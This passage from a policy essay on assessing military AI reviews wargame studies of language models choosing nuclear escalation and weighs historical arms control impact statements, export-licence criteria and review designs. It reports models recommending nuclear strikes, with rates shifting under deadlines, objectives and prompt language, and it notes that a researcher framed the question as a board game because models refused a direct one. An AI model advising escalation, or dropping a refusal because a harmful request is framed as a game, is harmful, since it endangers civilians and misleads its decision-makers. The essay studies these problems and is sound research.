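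Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game and used nuclear weapons in 17% of them. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

The largest test so far comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the American military. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and wording and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models chose to threaten nuclear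 use in 8% to 22% of answers.

Part of the gap between Payne's 95% and this 2% arises because Payne's figure is per game and this one is per decision. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of games would include at least one use. Although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, the rest of the gap must come from differences in the models and the set-up, such as an opponent that retaliates and a game that one side has to win.

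Jensen and colleagues also asked models about arms control, which bears on arms races. Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always cooperate on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful in escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The answer options may exaggerate this, because they were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

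### From a model's choice to a person's

If a person makes the decision, the model's own choices are only one part of the calculation. Suppose an official would use force in a share $h$ of crises without advice, and a model recommends force in a share $m$. Let $u$ be how often the advice moves an official from restraint to force, and $d$ how often it moves one from force to restraint. If the official and the model judge independently, the use of force changes by

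$$(1-h)\,m\,u - h\,(1-m)\,d$$

A hawkish model can raise or lower the use of force, depending on how officials treat its advice. In an invented example, officials alone use force in 20% of crises, and the model recommends it in 60%. If officials defer to the model in a quarter of disagreements, whether it advises force or restraint, they use force in 30% of crises. If they distrust aggressive advice and defer in only 5% of disagreements when the model advises force, but in half when it advises restraint, they use force in 18.4%.

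The simulations measure only $m$. The other numbers in the formula depend on the people and how they work with the machine, so the question is as much about teaming as about escalation. The formula also leaves out the influence of a model that drafts the list of options, which can affect a decision even if nobody follows the model's recommendation.

No published study seems to compare officials who receive a language model's advice during a crisis game with officials who don't. The nearest evidence comes from targeting. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a realistic replica of an AI targeting aid. The researchers found strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and did not find automation bias. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

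If officials in a crisis reacted the same way, $u$ would be low and an aggressive model would do less harm than its choices alone suggest. But approving one strike in a survey is very different from managing a crisis over several days. A reader of Schneier's post also pointed to reports that operators in Gaza approved some of an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, which seems inconsistent with aversion.

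### Prompts, games and menus

The language and wording of a prompt can change how often a model recommends a nuclear launch. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%, although this instruction adds no fact about the crisis. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs in every language.

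Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. This is a serious problem for the whole method, because a model that destroys an opponent in a game may be playing the game correctly, and might refuse if it thought the situation was real. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the scenario was a simulation, but naming the states after colours was a strong hint that it was.

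In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect that earlier studies measured the effects of game design more than the models' own tendencies. They simulated a border dispute between two nuclear states and let the models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models found peaceful ways out, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed when that side was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference. They contrast their explanation with that of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training texts that contain a lot of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation.

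The two explanations call for different remedies. A ministry can quickly rewrite an objective, but it can't easily change a model's training data. Even if League and Dawson are right, an assessor can't dismiss the escalation as an artefact, because real commanders routinely give their staff objectives. Rivera and colleagues similarly argue that human operators will probably give any deployed model goals and history.

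A 2025 reply, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that simple interventions by the user reduced escalation in the game designed by Rivera and colleagues. This is encouraging for careful users, but it also suggests that a careless or angry user could make the model escalate more.

Fixed menus of options are easier to defend. Jensen and colleagues point out that military planners also give commanders a few courses of action to choose from, and that a menu lets researchers change one thing at a time. When they checked, models rejected the menu in 19% of the escalation answers. Payne's menu can't have forced his models to escalate, because it included many concessions.

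### Missing people and old models

Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues compares models with people in the same crisis. Without such a comparison, even a simple result is hard to interpret. Jensen and colleagues found that the answers matched across all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts. Five experts might agree even less often, but the repeated runs are closer to asking one adviser the same question five times, and an assessor would also worry if that adviser's answer kept changing.

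New models also come out faster than researchers can study them. The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026 includes GPT-5.2, which Payne had tested by February. None of these studies covers a model released in the second half of 2026. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a command could replace its model several times before researchers published results on the first. Results for an older model don't reliably predict how the next one will behave. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the safety-trained models that Rivera and colleagues tested, and GPT-4 was one of the least.

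### Tests worth adopting, and grounds for refusal

An assessor can already adopt much of the method, provided the ministry tests the system it will use, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every question, shuffling the options, changing the country that receives the advice and allowing answers outside the menu. The other studies suggest some additions:

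- Run each crisis with and without a deadline, and with and without an explicit objective.
- Repeat it in every language that staff and allies will use.
- Count violent, nuclear and unlawful proposals separately, and keep accidents apart from choices.
- Repeat everything when the supplier changes the model.

None of these studies proposes a pass mark. Jensen and colleagues decline to say how much consistency is enough, and Drinkall has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. A ceiling on the escalation score would be a bad rule, because a model that uses nuclear weapons can score lower than one that doesn't. A model that always advised restraint would also pass, but opponents could exploit it, as they did in Payne's games without deadlines once they learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

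Proposals that no commander could lawfully approve are a better reason to refuse a system. Suppose a tool proposes 500 strikes a day and one in 1,000, or one every two days, is on a working hospital with no military use. A tester can easily collect 3,000 proposals from software, and if none is of this kind, the tester can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one turns up in the first hundred, the ministry should refuse that version until the developers have fixed it and the tester has restarted the test. The ministry would still have to choose the acceptable rate.

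DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question on 42% of escalation prompts. Such inconsistency could justify a ministry's decision to let a model summarise reports but not recommend a response.

The most relevant test would measure how a model's advice changes officers' decisions. Officers would all work through the same crises, and a random half would receive the model's advice. Beforehand, experts would mark the crises in which force is defensible. If 20% of officers choose force without advice, the ministry would need about 290 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Testing that many individuals is feasible, but testing that many whole staffs is not, since even 214 experts made only 48 teams. The ministry could refuse the system if advice raised the use of force by more than a margin set in advance and the extra force came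 mainly in crises where the experts had judged it indefensible.

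## Assessments that do consider the effect on other states

A ministry can test a model and refuse it if it gives bad advice, but the tests don't show how a rival will react to the purchase. Governments have tried to assess such reactions before. From 1975 to 1994, American law required officials to analyse how major weapons programmes would affect arms control, and many states must still consider regional peace before they approve an arms export.

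### The American arms control impact statements

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was a small American agency founded in 1961 to advise the president. By 1974 many in Congress thought it had lost influence, so an amendment of 29 November 1975 required certain budget requests to come with "a complete statement analyzing the impact" on arms control policy and negotiations. In *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*, Staats (1977), then head of the audit body GAO, lists the programmes the amendment covered.

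- All programmes for nuclear weapons, and for the facilities and vehicles meant mainly to deliver them.
- Any other arms programme expected to cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year.
- Any other weapons or technology programme that the National Security Council, on ACDA's advice, thought might significantly affect arms control.

Arms control had a broad meaning here. ACDA's stated aims were to make war less likely, make it less violent if it came, and reduce the economic burden of military programmes. Officials were supposed to weigh whether a programme strengthened deterrence, whether other states could verify it, and whether it encouraged an arms race. A full statement could therefore have covered both arms races and the threshold for using force, which today's project forms mostly omit.

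The statements were poor. ACDA thought about 70 defence programmes might need one in the first year, but Congress received 16. Most were one paragraph long and dealt overwhelmingly with the programme's benefits. They arrived in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the defence budget. The second set, in January 1977, had 26 statements and a list of 76 further programmes that officials described as having no "prima facie" impact. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of those 76 should have had a statement.

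A year later the coverage was still incomplete. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found 300 budget items that met the legal criteria, and the statements covered about half of them. ACDA considered some of the rest unimportant. It had overlooked others, partly because its staff had worked from the previous year's budget.

### Why the statements said so little

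In the first year, the Department of Defense and the agency that developed nuclear warheads drafted the statements on their own programmes. ACDA agreed only to comment, because it depended on them for information and did not want to become their public critic. In the second year, National Security Council staff edited ACDA's internal analyses into statements instead, but Staats saw little difference in quality between the two years.

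Defence officials openly said they felt compelled to disclose as little as possible, because they expected critics to use the statements against their programmes. One told GAO that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot" and was now complaining that they weren't doing it.

This fear also damaged ACDA's other work. Defence officials who used to answer questions by telephone began to insist on meetings to discuss what ACDA wanted and why. Sometimes they let its analysts read a document but not take notes. ACDA could appeal but rarely did, because it was saving its influence for treaty negotiations.

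The drafters' self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. GAO compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the statements that Congress received. The internal versions were longer, but only a few listed additional drawbacks. So a more independent author might have given Congress more description but not much more analysis, although GAO accepted that ACDA might have written differently for Congress than for its own director.

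The officials also lacked a shared method. ACDA had drafted some sensible questions, such as whether a programme would improve warning of an attack, reduce instability in a crisis or raise the threshold for using nuclear weapons, but it never formally adopted them. The departments argued over basic terms too. Defence officials took "negotiations" to mean talks already under way, while ACDA also wanted to consider future talks that a weapon might make easier or impossible. Defence officials prevailed, and their definition excluded most of what an early assessment could have influenced.

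The cost thresholds brought in routine purchases of ammunition, which had little effect on arms control, and left out weapons that were cheap but alarming, such as some chemical weapons. The thresholds would work badly for software for the same reason. GAO also worried that a department could split a programme to stay below the threshold, though it found no case of a department doing so deliberately.

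Congress responded to some of this in 1978 by extending the law to technology with potential military uses and providing for requests that grouped related programmes, according to the amendment notes in U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. ACDA also took over most of the drafting. In a memo to the departments, *Interagency Review of the Fiscal Year 1979 Arms Control Impact Statements* (1977), the agency explained that its staff would circulate the analyses first and then ask for comments.

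### Did a statement ever change a decision?

The best candidate is the assessment of the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen warhead designed to kill mainly through radiation. In July 1977 ACDA warned the White House that producing it could jeopardise arms talks with the Soviet Union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Weapon ‘threat to S.A.L.T.'*. The executive branch also sent Congress a statement on the warhead for the Lance missile, one of the weapons that could carry a neutron bomb. The Congressional Research Service (1977) evaluated whether the statement was adequate. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb*, Senator John Heinz cited the legal requirement for such statements and said Congress had introduced it partly to prevent hasty decisions.

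The Senate approved the money but reserved a right for Congress to reverse a decision to produce the neutron bomb, according to a contemporary newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. President Carter deferred production in April 1978. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* describes an international uproar involving leaders in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, so Carter had many reasons to hesitate besides a statement to Congress. President Reagan later had the weapons built and stored. The law probably gave sceptical senators a useful argument, but there is no good evidence that the statement itself determined any of these decisions.

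Some legislators tried to give the statements more force. A bill summarised in Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 984* would have barred spending on a nuclear warhead for the SM-2, a naval missile, without an arms control impact statement. The general law had no comparable penalty for a missing statement, and it prohibited courts from compelling officials to comply.

That prohibition may explain much of the contrast Koplow draws in *Un-Repeal* between arms control impact statements and environmental ones. Congress had introduced environmental impact statements only a few years earlier, and they spread to other levels of American government and around the world. Opponents of a dam or a road can sue if the environmental statement is inadequate. Koplow calls the arms control statements a "conspicuous failure" that used immense bureaucratic resources and hardly ever changed an outcome,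 but he wants to revive them in a modified form.

Officials were still sending statements to Congress in March 1992, according to the Congressional Record index *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. A law meant to strengthen the agency ended the duty to assess on 30 April 1994. Senator Claiborne Pell, who had directed the drafting of the bill, said it would remove "outdated or redundant reporting requirements" and free staff for other work (Congressional Record, 1994).

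American law no longer requires anyone to write the assessment, but departments must still give the secretary of state, who has taken over ACDA's role, full and timely information about the same kinds of programme, with the same thresholds of $250 million and $50 million. This is the information an assessor would need.

### What exporters have to ask

Pell's bill also required officials, before licensing an arms export, to consider ACDA's assessment of whether it would contribute to an arms race or "increase the possibility of outbreak or escalation of conflict". ACDA's director could recommend that the president refuse a sale. The two questions in ACDA's assessment are almost exactly those missing from the Pentagon's guide to AI risk, but they concern weapons for foreign buyers, not for American forces.

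European governments must consider the effect on other states when they license arms exports. The fourth of the eight criteria in the European Union's 2008 Common Position covers regional peace, security and stability. Under it, a member state must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment aggressively against another country or to assert a territorial claim by force. Officials consider whether the buyer is in a conflict or likely to be in one, whether it has pursued a territorial claim by force before, and whether it has a legitimate need for the equipment. Under the British criteria, revised in 2021, officials consider more broadly whether the goods would, overall, undermine peace and security.

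The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires each state party to assess, before exporting arms, whether they would "contribute to or undermine peace and security", and to consider measures that could reduce the risk. If an "overriding risk" of the harms listed in the treaty remains, the state must refuse the export. But the treaty mostly covers physical weapons, such as combat aircraft and missiles, and their ammunition and parts. The European military list also covers specially designed military software, so it suits a targeting tool better.

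Suppose a European company sells the same armed drone to its own government and to a foreign one. An official has to consider the foreign buyer's disputes with its neighbours, but nobody has to ask the equivalent question about the domestic sale, even if the home country has a territorial dispute of its own. This is understandable, since few governments would conclude in writing that they were the likely aggressor. Still, the export assessment shows that officials can make a structured judgement about relations between states without knowing the exact probability of a war.

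The export test is easier to apply to an arms sale than it would be to a ministry's own AI. A licensing officer assesses one named buyer, often with years of diplomatic reporting to draw on, and can refuse the sale. The "clear risk" threshold also covers mainly the obvious cases. It would be unlikely to cover a drone sale that makes a neighbour spend 2% more on air defence, or one of fifty small sales that together help to start an arms race.

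Governments have commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve arms sales, and outsiders rarely see their reasoning. In the best-known British case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that the government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia to use in Yemen, because ministers had not properly assessed whether past Saudi strikes had broken the law of war. That case concerned a different criterion, conduct during a war, and lawyers could point to particular strikes. It is much harder to prove in court that an official misjudged regional stability. But the ruling suggests that a legal duty makes officials keep a record that a court can examine. The American impact statements were never subject to that scrutiny.

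EU member states also tell each other when they refuse an export licence and why. If another member wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years, it must first consult the state that refused. It can still approve the sale, but it has to explain its decision. This modestly weakens exporters' usual excuse that somebody else would make the sale anyway.

### What states have written about military AI

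Diplomatic texts on military AI mention effects between states, but none creates a duty like the one in the Arms Trade Treaty. In a December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race" and a lower threshold for conflict. In another resolution that month, on military AI more generally, it asked states for their views. Neither resolution is binding, and neither requires states to assess their own programmes for effects between states.

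The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have taken a similar approach. The Blueprint for Action, agreed in Seoul in September 2024, isn't legally binding. The United States endorsed it but China did not, and neither endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026. A government could keep every promise in such a document without considering what its latest system would lead a neighbouring state to buy.

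In a 2021 position paper, China urged states, and major powers in particular, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. It also warned of miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. Unlike most ministries' risk forms, the paper treats the pursuit of advantage as a possible harm. But it doesn't commit China to examining its own programmes, and the restraint it recommends would serve China's interests, since China is trying to catch up with a stronger military.

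The two countries have since talked directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

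Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included it. An assessor should treat it as one participant's report, not as a commitment that either side could hold the other to. The incident channel may be more useful, but it helps after something has gone wrong and wouldn't tell either government how its own purchases affect the other's.

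### Two research projects on strategic effects

In March 2024, Britain's MOD and foreign ministry commissioned RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a one-month study of how military AI could create risks and opportunities at the strategic level. The MOD's own directive leaves out this kind of study. The researchers reviewed about 200 sources, chosen from a longlist of 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the UN, NATO, companies and universities. They also drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries, and revised their framework with the two ministries during the study.

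RAND Europe found that discussions of military AI concentrate on tactics and immediate effects, although second- and third-order effects may matter more. It put four groups of risk at the top:

- manipulated information, such as deepfakes, that distorts military decisions in a crisis
- non-state groups that gain dangerous new capabilities, in the worst case biological weapons
- linked changes in the balance between attack and defence, in escalation and in nuclear deterrence
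- catastrophic safety and security failures from a future artificial general intelligence

The third group relates most closely to arms races and the threshold for force. A ministry could use it to decide which systems to examine more closely. For example, software that finds mobile missile launchers might threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, while software that schedules aircraft repairs probably would not. But the ranking rests on expert judgement gathered in a month, and it covers military AI as a whole, so it can't provide a score for one targeting tool. RAND Europe's proposals are also mostly about influencing others, including by shaping international rules and limiting what hostile states and terrorists can deploy. They put less weight on what Britain's own purchases might provoke.

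Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* describes the Australian project, which studied AI in the decision to go to war. Researchers from fields such as political science, law, philosophy and engineering each identified a risk or an opportunity and proposed a response. They met at two workshops, in June 2023 and July 2024, and then discussed their proposals with nine senior officials, five from Defence and the others from foreign affairs, industry and home affairs. A real assessment of effects between states would need a similar mix of people.

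The project organised its work around four "complications". AI may displace human judgement, with effects on deterrence and escalation. Leaders may accept its output too readily. Its opacity may make a decision to use force less legitimate. And it may change how organisations and chains of command work. The first of these led to the proposals that bear most directly on rivals:

- **Look beyond the launch order.** Benjamin Zala wants risk assessments to cover early-warning intelligence and non-nuclear weapons that affect nuclear deterrence, such as precision missiles and missile defence. Allies without nuclear weapons should assess theirs too.
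- **Test systems against each other.** Ashley Deeks suggests that Australia and its closest intelligence allies test how their AI systems interact, as adversaries as well as partners. Two systems that each behave well alone might escalate when they meet.
- **Consider how the other side will judge a mistake.** Deeks thinks that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. States should therefore hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people.
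- **Decide beforehand what triggers a new assessment.** Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams want trained experts to identify the points in a system's life at which the risks need another look.

Deeks's test is the most practical of these, because a ministry can run it without a rival's cooperation. The ministry would have to guess how the rival's software behaves, but even a crude version of the test might reveal a dangerous loop. Her claim about forgiveness is less certain. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted more calmly to losing a machine than to losing a crew, but none of them had to respond to a machine killing people by mistake. A survey experiment could test this quite cheaply.

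Luba Zatsepina argues that competition over AI in nuclear command "can and will" lead to an arms race. She recommends regular risk assessments, and that nuclear states exchange data and research safety together. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful. They used thought experiments on past crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, to argue that AI could help leaders see when an opponent is acting out of fear, and when their own actions have caused that fear. None of the researchers gives a scale for rating these effects, so their briefs would help an assessor choose questions but not score the answers.

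### A question on the project form

The simplest design is to add a question about other states to the form that each project already completes. On its own, this would probably fail. Busy officials whose answers nobody checked dealt with such a question by listing 76 programmes as having no "prima facie" impact, and a project team knows even less about foreign governments than those officials did.

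A form could still be useful for sorting. It would ask for facts that the team knows, instead of a forecast:

- Does the system do work that now puts soldiers at risk?
- Could it find or strike targets that the force can't reach today, especially nuclear forces or command posts?
- Does it shorten the time that leaders or commanders have to decide?
- Will other states be able to see it, or learn what it can do?

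If the answer is "yes", the project would go to people who can judge the consequences. This would catch cheap software that falls below a cost threshold. The question would also be harder to evade than one about probability, because a reviewer can check whether a drone replaces an infantry patrol.

### A yearly review of all military AI

A review of the whole portfolio is better suited to assessing effects that build up across many systems. Critics of the first impact statements wanted to assess related programmes together, because the effect of one weapon can depend on what else a state deploys and when. Black similarly argues that AI's influence on the military balance will depend on how technology combines with organisation, culture and doctrine. A reviewer could not see how these combine from a list of systems alone.

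Preparing such assessments need not take much staff time. ACDA's staff spent 6,400 hours on the second set of statements, or about 250 hours for each of the 26. That is equivalent to between three and four people working full time for a year. ACDA's director said that much of the time went on arguments about what the law meant. Defence officials also worked on the statements, and one estimated that they took up 20 to 30% of his working hours over six months.

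A review's timing matters more than its length. The first statements reached Congress too late to affect the defence budget, so a review should be due before ministers settle the budget. It should also compare alternatives, because two systems might be equally useful in defence while only one threatens a rival's nuclear forces. A minister could then choose the other without giving up any military strength.

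Reviewers could also make forecasts that others can check. Suppose they give a 30% chance that a named rival will field a similar system within two years. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score 0.49 if the rival fields the system and 0.09 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so reviewers who average more than that over many forecasts would have done better by answering 50% every time.

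A record of forecasts would show whether the reviewers know the rival well, which a rating of "medium" can't do. Good scores wouldn't prove that the reviewers understand their own country's influence on the rival, because that would take two forecasts, one in case the ministry fields the system and one in case it doesn't, and only one of them can ever be checked.

### An independent body

An independent assessor has less reason to protect a programme, but ACDA's history shows that independence can achieve little without access and authority. ACDA was legally separate from the Pentagon but still depended on its goodwill. Hatch (1994), in *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future*, told the Senate that the agency had too little work of its own in the field to have influence in Washington, and that its experts had left for the departments where decisions were made. Hatch wanted to abolish ACDA and relied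 partly on a critical report by its inspector general, though he acknowledged that the inspector general wanted to revive the agency.

Staats suggested two ways to reduce the dependence. Congress could do its own analyses, using executive branch data on a weapon's performance, mission, numbers and schedule. Or it could require large research projects with possible military uses to set aside a fixed share of their money for arms control studies. Even a tiny share would now be a large sum. One-tenth of 1% of the $54.6 billion requested for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is about $55 million, close to the $57.5 million (not adjusted for inflation) that Pell's bill authorised for the whole of ACDA in 1994. Staats recognised that the difficulty is finding people who understand both the technology and the negotiations but have no stake in the project.

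An independent body also needs a way to make its findings matter. The power to stop a weapon would probably be too much, because elected ministers should decide how to defend a country. A weaker rule would withhold money for a flagged system until the assessment is complete and a minister has replied to it in writing, whether or not the minister agrees with it.

### Exchanging information with rivals

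All of these designs rely on guesses about a rival, and only contact with the rival can replace some of those guesses with facts. Zala recommends regular dialogues about dangers and red lines, and ways to exchange information. States could begin by sharing information that doesn't reveal how a system works, such as which decisions they reserve for people, when they plan large exercises with autonomous systems, and whom to call when a drone strays across a border.

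A rival has reason to mislead. It may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles in 1957, or describe a weapon as harmless. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to confirm that a drone will always wait for a person's approval, since a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Information exchange would therefore work best for claims that later events can test. For example, a government that announces an exercise and then holds it as described gives some evidence that its next announcement is honest.

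### Secrecy, self-interest and acting alone

Secrecy is a real obstacle to these assessments. Defence officials told GAO, the government's auditor, that revealing how many of a weapon were on order and when they would be delivered could help an enemy, but a rival's reaction depends on those facts. Officials can also use secrecy for convenience. When GAO asked for the list of additional programmes that ACDA had considered assessing, officials refused, saying it was an internal working paper.

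A ministry could publish the list of systems covered, the questions and the general conclusions, and keep the details in a classified annex for a parliamentary committee. A completely secret review could still improve decisions, but it wouldn't reassure a rival, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had happened. Secrecy also affects the forecast, because a rival can't respond to a system it doesn't know about. The reviewers would have to estimate what happens when the rival finds out, perhaps suddenly and in a crisis.

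The assessor's own interest is a problem in every design, including the independent one. A programme office wants approval, and an arms control agency may need alarming findings to justify its budget. A document in the Ford Library records an older complaint that impact statements would threaten the defence secretary's primary responsibility for weapons policy. Having different people write different parts of the assessment could help with the problem of self-interest. The programme office would describe the system, foreign policy and intelligence staff would judge the likely reaction, and an auditor would later compare that judgement with what happened.

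The most common objection is that if a rival will build the weapon anyway, a state that holds back only makes itself weaker. This can be true, as the earlier two-state example of a race showed. But a state can assess a weapon's effect on rivals without holding back, and the American law never required anyone to cancel a weapon. A minister might read that a rival will probably respond within two years, approve the system anyway, and order the defences needed against that response.

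An assessment can also show what a state could usefully offer in negotiations. ACDA wanted the statements to cover the negotiating options that a weapon might open or foreclose, and for military AI this may be the most valuable part. If the reviewers find that a rival mainly fears one feature, such as the ability to track its missile launchers, the government can offer to limit that feature in return for a similar limit on the other side, without giving anything up first. The best time to make the offer is before the system enters service, because after that the rival may already have paid for a countermeasure.
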